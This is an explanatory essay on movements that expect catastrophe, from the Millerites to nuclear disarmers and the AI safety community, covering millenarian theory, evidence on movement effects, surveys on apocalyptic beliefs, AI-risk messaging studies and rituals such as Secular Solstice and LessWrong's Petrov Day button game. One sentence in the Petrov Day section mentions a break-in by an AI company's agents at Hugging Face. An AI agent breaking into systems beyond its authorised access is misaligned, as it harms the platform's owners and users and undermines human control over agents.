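# Movements that expect a catastrophe or transformation, and whether they change the risk

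## What these movements are and how their effects can be judged

Some social movements form because their members expect a catastrophe or transformation, such as the end of the world, a nuclear war, mass famine or machines that surpass humans. Some members pray or preach, while others do research, lobby officials or march. The question is whether organising in this way makes a catastrophe less likely or mainly gives members a community and an identity. A movement can do both, and it can also make matters worse.

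Most of the evidence in the literature concerns five movements. The Millerites were Americans who followed William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher, in expecting Christ to return in about 1843 and then, after a recalculation, on 22 October 1844. The atomic scientists had helped to build the first nuclear weapons and from 1945 campaigned for international control of them. Mass disarmament movements took up the cause from the late 1950s. Population campaigners, most active in the 1960s and 1970s, expected population to outgrow the food supply and pressed governments to lower birth rates. Environmentalists are a much broader group, and only some expect a catastrophe, today usually from climate change. The AI safety movement consists of researchers, funders, campaigners and online communities who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of its members speak of existential risk,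 which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Religious and secular versions

A millenarian movement is a group that expects an imminent, collective and total transformation of the world. The word goes back to the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, and many scholars say "millennialism" for the same belief. The classic definition is that of Norman Cohn, a historian of revolutionary sects in medieval and Reformation Europe. Cohn's believers await a salvation that meets five criteria:

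- It is collective, so the faithful enjoy it as a group.
- It is terrestrial: it happens on this earth and not in a heaven.
- It is imminent, coming both soon and suddenly.
- It is total, bringing perfection and not just an improvement on the present.
- Agencies that the believers regard as supernatural bring it about.

In *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024), the historian of religions Catherine Wessinger quotes this list and finds it too narrow for the groups that scholars have studied since. Some of these groups expect a heavenly salvation, or one that is less than total, and some do not think of the agents who bring it about as supernatural. Wessinger's own definition still includes an imminent transition to a collective salvation, which a "divine or superhuman agent" achieves alone or with human help. According to CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in a reference work on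 apocalyptic movements, the wider wording also covers "secular" cases such as UFO groups that expect extraterrestrials to intervene.

Wessinger also distinguishes catastrophic from progressive millennialism. Catastrophic millennialists believe that humanity is in constant decline and that a superhuman agent must destroy the present world before the new one can begin. Progressive millennialists believe that society is improving and that humans can build the collective salvation on earth by working according to a divine or superhuman plan. Wessinger developed the second category from the case of Annie Besant, a British Theosophist and campaigner for Indian home rule who believed in progress and also announced a messiah. Scholars had assumed that belief in progress and the expectation of a messiah did not go together.

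A movement is "progressive" if its members believe that people can build the perfect society themselves, however fast they try to do it and whatever harm it causes. Some of these movements are slow and mild, as the word suggests. One Korean movement runs etiquette camps for children and expects a perfect Confucian society to emerge gradually. But contributors to a volume that Wessinger edited also apply the label to Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign in which some thirty million people starved, and to the rule of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia.

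These categories also fit movements without a god, at least partly. In the 2008 book chapter *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes finds the same impulses in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which appealed to science, the people and the state where older movements had appealed to prophecy and the Kingdom of Heaven. Campaigns against nuclear war or dangerous AI share some of the pattern, because the event they expect would strike everyone together and change nearly everything, and it may come within the members' lifetimes.

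These campaigns lack other parts of the pattern, such as a supernatural agent and, usually, a date fixed by scripture. Most of the campaigners assign a probability to the catastrophe, whereas Miller was certain of it, and they think people can stop it. Nuclear disarmers also don't expect salvation to follow the catastrophe, and the best outcome for them is that it never happens. The AI safety movement is somewhat closer to the full pattern because many of its members also expect that advanced AI, if it goes well, could end much of human disease and poverty.

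Wessinger describes religious groups that believe an apocalypse is coming and try to avert it. Members of the Church Universal and Triumphant chant invocations for this purpose, and the Baysiders, who are Catholics, pray the rosary. Scholars call this avertive apocalypticism, and it is probably the closest religious precedent for the movements that lobby and do research to prevent a catastrophe.

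A belief can meet Cohn's criteria for millenarianism and still be well supported by evidence, because the criteria classify beliefs by their content. Hughes argues more narrowly that millennial habits of thought bias how people assess catastrophic risks and choose what to do about them. That is a reason to check the evidence for a predicted disaster carefully, but it is not evidence that the disaster won't happen.

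### Four levels of effect

Movements usually act through social movement organisations, which are formal bodies with staff, money or members that pursue a movement's aims. Greenpeace is an example. These organisations can have effects at four levels, and there is less evidence for each level than for the one before.

| Level | What changes | What an observer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Beliefs, friendships, careers, giving | Membership, surveys, life histories |
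| Public attention and opinion | How many people know of the danger and worry about it | Press coverage, polls |
| Policy | Laws, treaties, budgets, company decisions | Votes, texts, spending, enforcement |
| The hazard | The probability or severity of the event itself | Stand-ins only, such as numbers of warheads or tonnes of emissions |

Protest researchers have used similar scales for decades. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998), a review of the field, describes one that the political scientist Paul Schumaker drew up in 1975. It has five steps. A government may give a movement access, put its demand on the agenda, adopt a policy, and carry the policy out (Schumaker's "output"), and the policy may then have an impact on the problem. The last step is the closest precedent for the fourth level here.

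The steps differ in who controls them. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, point out that an organisation can itself recruit people and build a shared identity, whereas political results depend on legislators, officials and judges, who face many other pressures. The hazard itself depends on yet other people, such as missile crews, farmers, power companies or AI developers. A movement can therefore serve its members well for years without achieving anything else. Amenta and colleagues also report that protest has the most influence when governments are deciding which issues to take up, and less over what happens afterwards.

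The middle levels can matter a good deal. Amenta and Polletta (2019) argue in *The Cultural Impacts of Social Movements* that the most important effects of movements are often cultural, including shifts in public opinion. But these are different from effects on a hazard. In 1995 the oil company Shell planned to dump the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, at sea. Greenpeace warned of an ecological disaster and called for a boycott, drivers avoided Shell's filling stations, especially in Germany, and within weeks the company gave up the plan. Greenpeace had won over the public and changed a corporate decision, but the danger to the sea hardly changed, because the Brent Spar was one structure among hundreds, and Greenpeace later apologised to Shell for greatly overstating how much oil was left inside.

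### Gamson's 53 groups

The best-known attempt to measure success across many movements is *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), by the American sociologist William Gamson. Gamson traced the histories of 53 groups that had challenged those in power in the United States between 1800 and 1945. The groups were a random sample (Giugni, *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, 2008), which matters because most research on the subject consists of case studies of the largest movements.

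Gamson scored each group on two measures. Acceptance meant that its opponents had come to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. New advantages meant that the people it spoke for gained something during the challenge or its aftermath. Gamson called the outcome a full response if a group had both, preemption if it had only new advantages, co-optation if it had only acceptance, and collapse if it had neither.

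Groups did better when they had a single demand rather than several, when they offered selective incentives (benefits that only contributors receive), and when they had a centralised, bureaucratic structure and no factions. Groups that used violence or disruption tended to succeed, while groups that were targets of violence tended to fail.

Three teams reanalysed the data, which Gamson had printed in the book, and largely agreed that a group's own goals and organisation matter. But Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, which depended instead on whether a national crisis had created an opportunity. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, collects further objections: 53 cases are few, a large share of them were trade unions, and one group's success may have depended on another's. When Amenta and colleagues reviewed the wider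 dispute, scholars still disagreed about whether movements caused most important political change or rarely had any influence.

Movements that fear a catastrophe pose a more basic problem that better statistics would not solve, because neither measure tracks risk. Acceptance measures who gets a hearing, but a group of worried scientists may sit on every advisory commission while the arsenals grow. New advantages do measure a result, but one that can be observed and that goes to an identifiable group, such as women gaining the vote. The beneficiaries of a prevented famine or war are everyone who would have died in it, and nobody can name them.

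Later typologies come a little closer. The political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi counted not only new advantages that a movement wins but also "reactive" effects, meaning new disadvantages that it prevents. This category works when a government announces a plan, such as one for a power station, and then drops it, but catastrophes aren't announced in this way. Amenta and colleagues add that a group can reach its stated goal with negligible consequences, or fall short of it and still win a great deal. A movement that demanded the abolition of all nuclear weapons and obtained better locks on them would fail by its own programme, but it might still have lowered the risk.

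### The missing comparison

A claim that a movement lowered a risk compares what happened with what would have happened without the movement or action. Nobody can observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual. Even in the Brent Spar case, where Shell retreated within weeks of the boycott, Giugni does not rule out that a third party, such as a politician, changed Shell's mind.

Giugni uses a scheme by the sociologist Charles Tilly to show where the confusion comes from. The scheme has three overlapping circles: everything a movement demands, everything its actions cause, and everything that outside events cause. The movement alone brought about what it asked for only where the first two circles overlap outside the third. Its other demands that come true do so through its own efforts combined with outside events, or through outside events alone. Its actions also have results it never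 asked for. A demand that came true looks much the same from a distance, whichever of these causes produced it.

Researchers can partly judge a movement's effects by comparing cases. They have compared American neighbourhoods that had riots in the 1960s with others that did not, and antinuclear movements across four democracies. Some have used rainfall to estimate the effects of protests, since rain keeps protesters at home for reasons unrelated to politics. Each method needs many protests or places, and an outcome that varies between them.

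It is hard to judge whether a movement has changed the risk of a global catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe and the outcome has so far always been the same: no nuclear war between great powers and no extinction. A rough calculation shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year without a disarmament movement, and that the movement either halves it or has no effect. The probability of getting through forty years without a nuclear war is then about 82 per cent if the movement halves the risk and about 67 per cent if it has no effect. Someone who began with even odds on the two possibilities should, after forty years without a nuclear war, be only 55 per cent confident that the movement halved the risk, because avoiding war was likely in either case. This is also why successful prevention can make a danger look as if it had never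 been real, which is called the preparedness paradox.

Disarmament campaigners and people who chant to avert the apocalypse can both point to a war that did not happen, so peace alone cannot show which of them, if either, reduced the risk. The campaigners' claim can be tested further, because inspectors can count the warheads that a treaty removes and historians can search the minutes of the meetings that led to it for signs of the movement's influence. No comparable record connects chanting to missiles. A judgement about a movement's effect on the danger therefore needs evidence that its members influenced the public, that the public influenced policy and that policy changed the physical danger, and it is only as strong as the evidence for the weakest of these steps.

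Such work is less exact than a clinical trial. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that the tools for evaluating services are nearly useless for political advocacy, where an effort that seems to be failing may suddenly succeed. They called evaluating advocacy "a craft requiring judgment and tacit knowledge".

Judging the last link, from policy to hazard, also requires a theory of the hazard, and people disagree about which theory is right. Someone who fears accidents and false alarms will think a treaty that cuts warheads reduces risk. Others, who believe that large arsenals deter attack, may accept that the movement brought about the treaty and conclude that it made war more likely.

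## How beliefs about the end affect willingness to act

People who expect the world to end soon can respond in opposite ways, depending on what else they believe about the end, such as who will cause it, whether anyone can avert it and whether it will be good or bad. Someone who thinks God has fixed the date may see no point in trying to prevent the end, while someone who thinks governments are drifting into nuclear war may give up a career to stop them.

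When Hughes wrote about this in 2008, most research on culture and risk concerned ordinary hazards such as handguns, nuclear power and genetically modified food. It followed a proposal of 1987 by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that people's cultural leanings, for instance towards equality or individualism, affect how dangerous they think a technology is. For threats to the whole species, Hughes added the biases of millennial thinking. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, lists the four that Hughes warns against:

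- Utopian optimists look forward to a wonderful future and underestimate the risks on the way.
- Apocalyptic pessimists overestimate the danger and neglect the chance of a good outcome.
- Fatalists think the predicted disaster is inevitable, so they do nothing about it.
- Exclusive messianists expect a redeemer or a chosen few to bring about the new world, which leaves everyone else with little to do.

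Optimism probably comes most easily to Wessinger's progressive millennialists, and pessimism and fatalism to the catastrophic ones. Underestimating and overestimating the danger can both lead to inaction, because an optimist may think progress will solve the problem and a pessimist may think nothing will. Hughes still thought millennial hopes and fears could usefully motivate people who watch for these biases. But the chapter is an interpretive essay, and Hughes did not measure how common each bias is among people who expect the end.

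### A survey of end-of-world beliefs

The psychologists Billet, White and two colleagues (2026) have since measured something close to this in *End of world beliefs are common*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. These respondents were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main survey, which makes it harder to fit a hypothesis to the results.

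The questionnaire has 25 items and scores each person separately on five facets of belief. Each respondent then read about one randomly assigned category of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (which included AI). Respondents said how severe they thought the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) quotes the three extreme actions from the paper: spending 10 per cent of US GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

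The table gives the direction of the main results, drawn from Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and from a university press release, UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*

| Facet | What it measures | What went with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Seeing the risk as more severe; more support for extreme action |
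| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it | Seeing the risk as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Theogenic causality | Whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | More acceptance of drastic measures |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be good or bad | For those who thought it good: more tolerance of the risk, and more support for extreme action |

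About 29 per cent of the respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Earlier research had suggested that people with this belief have short time horizons and care less about the future, but in this survey they were more willing than others to support costly measures. The fatalism that Hughes described appeared instead among people who believed the end would have a divine cause. The two beliefs often occur together, since evangelicals and Muslims scored high on divine causation and religious respondents thought the end more imminent than non-religious ones did. Belief in a divine cause does not rule out belief in a human one, as most respondents in every group thought that humans would play a part.

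StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. That is equivalent to a moderate correlation of roughly 0.4, which is respectable for a survey of attitudes but leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Political conservatism explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs themselves. StudyFinds contrasts this with the first two figures, but they are not comparable because those figures describe attitudes to risk.

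People who welcome the end were understandably more tolerant of risk, but they also supported more extreme action against the risks, which puzzled the researchers. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can bear threats that distress others. This explains their tolerance better than it explains their support for action. The questions may partly explain that support, since a person who looks forward to a new world could favour overthrowing the social order whether or not this would prevent a pandemic or a war.

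The survey cannot show that the beliefs cause the attitudes. The researchers randomly assigned the risk that people read about, but they could not assign the beliefs. People who already worry about climate change or war may conclude that the end is near, or a third trait may produce both the belief and the worry. The researchers controlled for some candidates, including neuroticism and conservatism. All the respondents were American and either belonged to an Abrahamic religion or had no religion. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* points out that Canadians took part in the pilot studies, but that those studies did not test whether the beliefs predict responses to risk. Above all, respondents who endorsed spending a tenth of GDP gave up nothing by saying so. Most people who endorse such spending will never join a movement, and those who do have to keep up their effort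 for years.

### Severity against efficacy

The sociologist Robert Benford studied how activists in the American nuclear disarmament movement motivated one another. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a review of research on how movements present their causes, describe the four kinds of reasons that Benford heard activists, supporters and recruits give for taking part. Benford called them vocabularies of motive:

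- Severity: the danger is terrible.
- Urgency: people must act now.
- Efficacy: action can make a difference.
- Propriety: people have a duty to act.

These reasons sometimes worked against each other. Activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. A single leaflet or march looks smaller when the danger is larger, and a short deadline seems to rule out slow methods such as winning elections. The activists made up for this with an elaborate language of duty, saying that people ought to oppose nuclear weapons whether or not the opposition succeeds.

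Duty is a durable motive because people can fail and still believe they were right to act. For the same reason, it gives them little cause to ask whether their methods work. When policy stays the same, people who march because they think it is right have less reason to try something else than people who march to change policy. A movement that relies on duty could therefore keep its members active for a long time without changing the risk. Benford's study does not show how often this happens, and in 2000 Benford and Snow were still calling for research on how much each vocabulary affects participation.

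The activists also disagreed, often bitterly, about the cause of the threat. Some peace groups blamed a general decline in morality or runaway technology. Others blamed the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. All but the most technological of these explanations would clearly count as "anthropogenic" on Billet's scale, but they imply different remedies. A belief that humans are causing a catastrophe may make people more willing to act without helping them choose a remedy, and some remedies will do nothing about the danger.

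### Fear appeals

For decades, psychologists have run experiments on a related question, mostly to improve health campaigns. They test fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing the harm they face if they ignore the message. The largest analysis, summarised in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people, from experiments between 1962 and 2014. In it, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues found that fear appeals nearly always work to some extent, and they identified no circumstances in which the appeals backfire.

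Some psychologists disagree, and their main theory resembles Benford's observation. In communication researcher Kim Witte's Extended Parallel Process Model, a frightened person weighs the threat against whether the available response would work and whether they could carry it out. If both seem likely, they act to control the danger. Otherwise they control their fear by rejecting the message. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the effect of fear itself as controversial, but reports a general consensus, which three meta-analyses support, that telling people how to cope with a threat helps.

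Albarracín's analysis is evidence against the popular idea that frightening people usually paralyses them. It does not contradict Benford's finding that activists lost confidence in their influence but stayed in the movement. The analysis is also less informative about catastrophes than about health. A person who is afraid of tetanus can get vaccinated, but no individual can do anything comparable about nuclear war. A campaigner can offer only a small share in a collective effort that may fail. Messages about such dangers are therefore likely to be weakest on efficacy, the part that researchers agree is useful.

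Even in health, the evidence is mostly about attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals had favourable effects on attitudes, intentions and the search for information, with larger effects on attitudes than intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

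### Messages about extinction from AI

A talk can change what an audience believes about AI risk, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports a survey at a Harvard event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Afterwards, 96 per cent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and started from a median of 50 per cent, so a general audience might respond differently. People who raised their estimates had also not necessarily decided to act.

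*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans read short messages, four at a time, and picked the most and least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

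Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They also use the last explanation to account for *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. People have no memory of an AI takeover, but the film's viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people then alive had experienced the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

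Fear of death is the least well supported of the three explanations. It implies that many people will dismiss a message about extinction because it frightens them, but Albarracín and colleagues found no such pattern in fifty years of experiments. The message test cannot settle the question because it only ranks messages against each other, and even the lowest-ranked message may persuade some people who would otherwise have heard nothing.

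The ranking also measures what people say would move them, which may not match what they do. In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own employment with political action, and often thought retraining was up to them. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for structural measures against AI risks in general. That concern might instead produce retraining schemes and age limits for chatbots, which could be worthwhile but would do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

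Critics of extinction warnings worry instead that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. To keep the writing uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, the likelihood and impact of those outcomes.

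The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The result most favourable to the critics came from the second experiment, where participants who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In every group of that experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

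This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make individuals stop caring about present harms. But the distraction argument is usually also about companies and governments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* breaks this broader argument into steps. Critics say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, makes technology executives prominent in policy debates and lets companies steer discussion towards the future. They would have to show that each of these happens, that talk of extinction causes it, and that it draws effort away from present harms. The paper questions several of the steps, but accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could be a distraction.

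*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. People who fill in a rating scale can worry about everything at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. Evidence that such institutions are distracted would have to come from their agendas and spending records.

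## Ritual, sacrifice and belonging

Work on a remote danger takes years and seldom shows results, and the worry caused by a talk or a headline may fade within a day. Movements that last usually give members other reasons to stay. They hold regular gatherings and ask members to give something up. Sociologists call these practices commitment mechanisms because they make members more likely to stay and contribute. The practices can work whether or not the group's beliefs are true, so they can sustain useless work as well as useful work.

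### How gathering binds people

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave the classic account of ritual and belonging in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912). He relied on other writers' reports of Aboriginal Australian societies, whose members spent part of the year hunting and gathering in small groups and then came together for ceremonies. They sang and danced, and each person's excitement increased everyone else's, which Durkheim called collective effervescence. The participants felt a power greater than themselves and attributed it to the sacred emblem at the centre of the ceremony. Durkheim thought the power was real but came from the group itself. The emblem reminded people of the feeling after they dispersed, but the feeling faded, so they had to meet again.

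In *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), the American sociologist Randall Collins extended the idea to secular occasions, including ordinary conversations. The process needs people in the same place, a boundary that shows who is taking part, a common object of attention and a shared mood. When people notice that the others share their focus and mood, both grow stronger. Their voices and movements fall into a common rhythm. If this works, people leave with a sense of solidarity and what Collins calls emotional energy, meaning confidence and a readiness to act. They also come to revere the objects or words that stand for the group and feel righteous anger at anyone who disrespects these symbols. The energy fades over time, and people look for another gathering to restore it.

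### What sacrifice adds

In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter asked why only a few of the utopian communities founded in the United States between 1780 and 1860 lasted. Kanter compared nine that survived for at least 25 years, including the Shakers and Oneida, with 21 that broke up sooner. The long-lived communities made more use of six mechanisms for building commitment.

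| Mechanism | Typical practice | Effect on members |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Giving up alcohol, meat or sex | They value a membership that has cost them something |
| Investment | Signing property over to the group, with no refund | Leaving becomes expensive |
| Renunciation | Limiting contact with outsiders, and sometimes ties within couples | They have fewer competing loyalties |
| Communion | Shared work, meals and ritual | They feel that they belong together |
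| Mortification | Confession and mutual criticism | They judge themselves by the group's standards |
| Transcendence | Awe at a leader or a doctrine | The group's demands seem right in themselves |

Some of these practices may result from survival rather than cause it, because a community that lasts fifty years has more time to develop rules and leave records of them than one that collapses in two.

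In the early 1990s, the economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed an explanation for how sacrifice can strengthen a group even if it changes nobody's feelings. The singing, friendship and mutual help in a congregation are better when more people contribute, but people can enjoy them without contributing, which economists call free riding. Leaders can't easily measure enthusiasm, but they can ban alcohol or require odd clothes. People with little interest then stay away. Those who join have fewer attractive things to do elsewhere, so they put more into the group.

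Suppose a group has ten members. Five contribute ten units of effort each, five contribute nothing, and each member's enjoyment equals the average contribution, which is five. The group then adopts a pointless rule that reduces each member's enjoyment by three units, and the five who contribute nothing leave because of it. The average contribution rises to ten, so each remaining member's enjoyment is seven, even with the rule. A much stricter rule would drive out contributors as well, so Iannaccone expected groups to do best at some intermediate level of strictness.

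Anthropologists have a closely related theory, in which a sacrifice is a signal. Someone who plans to exploit a group gains less from staying in it, and so is less willing to fast or sit through long services. Sosis's *Why aren't we all hutterites?* builds on the work of William Irons, who regarded religious ritual as a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment. Members who see one another make these sacrifices can trust one another and cooperate more.

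*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this theory using historical data on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Communes suit the test because they depended on shared work that any member could have left to others. The study counted the costly requirements that each commune imposed, such as bans on certain foods or possessions, limits on contact with outsiders, and compulsory rituals. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but among secular communes the number of requirements did not predict survival.

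Sosis explains the difference by arguing that nobody can check a sacred rule against its results. Members of a secular commune can ask what a ban on coffee is for and may decide it isn't worth the trouble. If Sosis is right, a secular movement can't expect to gain much loyalty just by demanding more from people. Its leaders would also have a motive to put some beliefs or practices beyond question, which is dangerous for a movement that has to assess a risk correctly.

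The evidence on religion itself is less clear than older studies suggested. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker followed 454 modern American communes from 1995. After controlling for other factors, they found that a commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land significantly affected its survival, but religion had no significant direct effect. Modern communes may differ from nineteenth-century ones, but earlier researchers mostly compared religious and secular communes without such controls, so they may have credited religion with the effects of size or property.

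### The Secular Solstice

The AI safety movement overlaps with the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning. The community formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued early on that advanced AI could kill everyone, and its main forum is the website LessWrong. Near the longest night of the year, rationalists in several cities hold a Secular Solstice. Raymond Arnold, who now helps run LessWrong, created it as a small gathering for people's living rooms.

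Ceremonies vary, but *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026* (Screwtape, 2026) describes a typical order, from light to darkness and back. The first part celebrates inventions such as the electric heater and the light bulb. The second turns to disease, hunger and worse dangers, some of them products of science, and often includes a "Moment of Darkness". The last part looks forward to what humanity could achieve if it survives. There are speeches and readings, and the audience sings together.

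These events have nearly all of Collins's ingredients, and the people who run them know it. Arnold has described the role as that of a "village priest", according to Religion News Service (2025), which also quotes a LessWrong user who called Solstice "the most Church Service shaped thing I have ever seen". A writer on the Secular Solstice website, who had already studied the theory of ritual, compared joining a first drum circle at a summer event to seeing red after only reading about it. In *What is Solstice 2024* (2024), the organisers argue that people can have the emotional weight of a religious holiday without making anything up, because the world contains enough that deserves awe or fear.

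The atmosphere depends on people joining in. The notice for *2025 Boston Solstice, Dec 27* (2025) warned newcomers to expect talk of death and "some social pressure to join in the singing". In *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* (2025), the host of a ceremony for twelve people around a table reports demanding an unusual amount of effort from them, and thinks knowing the crowd and preparing very well made this work.

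*General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* (Heninger, 2024) gives an outsider's account of the Berkeley ceremony. Heninger worked at an AI safety office and lived in a rationalist group house, but was also a Christian who went to church every week, and attended after about five people said they would like to hear a Christian's opinion of it. A long-time organiser from Boston replied to the post that the feeling of not belonging was accurate, because Solstice presupposes a worldview and includes no argument for it. This organiser considers the emotional core to be Yudkowsky's "Beyond the Reach of God", a reading whose message is that nothing guarantees humanity's survival.

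The organiser of the 2025 Bay Area ceremony wanted the audience to face the possibility that AI was quite likely to kill everyone soon, but did not want to persuade anyone that this was true. *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025) calls this a subtle goal with a narrow target, and asks people who felt alienated or worse off to fill in a feedback form. The target is narrow because of the process Collins describes, in which a person who sits in the dark among hundreds of people, all attending to the same danger, may well leave more convinced than before without any new evidence.

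### Petrov Day

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Rationalists have marked the date since 2007, when Yudkowsky named it Petrov Day. The booklet for one version of the *Petrov Day Ceremony* has people gather around a table after dark with eight candles and a candelabrum, and read texts aloud. *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026) updates the texts to include the expiry of New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

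Some groups added a red button to the table. If anyone pressed it, the ceremony ended and everyone went home in silence. In 2019 LessWrong's staff built an online version and emailed codes to 125 users. Any of them could have used their code to take down the site's front page for a day, but none did.

The following year 270 users received codes in an email that said the staff trusted them not to use the codes. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) reproduces the email. One of the users then received a message from a fake account called "petrov_day_admin_account", which said that the site would go down unless several users entered their codes within half an hour. The user entered the code about seven minutes later, and the front page went down about three hours after the exercise had begun.

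Participants disagreed about what this had taught them. Some concluded that they should never launch, whatever anyone tells them. Others thought the lesson was about the button, since attackers can deceive the people who control it, and each additional person with a code gives them another chance. Another user objected that nuclear deterrence works only if the other side believes you would launch. A contributor to *How would you run the Petrov Day game?* considered the fake message the best part of the exercise, because Petrov also had to deal with misleading information.

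The user who entered the code said it had seemed like "just a game". Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team replied that this description did not feel appropriate, and admitted he was very disappointed. This partly fits Collins's prediction that people get angry when someone treats a group's symbols lightly, although Habryka's tone was mild and others defended the user.

The result shows little about the character of rationalists. If each person with a code had a 1 per cent chance of using it, the page would have had about a 28 per cent chance of surviving with 125 people and less than a 7 per cent chance with 270. So one failure is compatible with nearly everyone in the group being reliable. The commenters who blamed the number of codes had the better argument, which also applies to real weapons.

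In 2021 LessWrong ran the exercise with the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. A hundred users of each site received codes by email, and both sites stayed up. But Ruby, the organiser, reports in *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) that only 70 recipients on one site and 30 on the other opened the email, so about half of the 200 recipients may not have known that they could press anything.

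Ruby nevertheless considered the year a failure, because some recipients had not wanted to take part. Nobody had asked them, and anyone who objected had to go along silently or press the button and face social sanctions, which could affect their job prospects. The other forum's organiser apologised in *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021) to anyone who had felt stressed.

The page went down twice in 2022. This time users could press the button anonymously. At first only those with high "karma", a score based on other users' votes, could press it, but the threshold fell during the day. After less than three hours, a programming error let a user with no karma take the page down. The staff restored it. With about two and a half hours left, when the threshold had fallen to 200 and some 1,500 users qualified, someone took it down again.

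*Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* (2022) draws two lessons. The first is that well-meaning engineers can cause a disaster through careless work. The second is that users with more than 300 karma do not press such buttons, since the page survived until the karma threshold fell below 300. The second lesson is weak, as the post acknowledges, because a user with high karma could have waited to be harder to identify.

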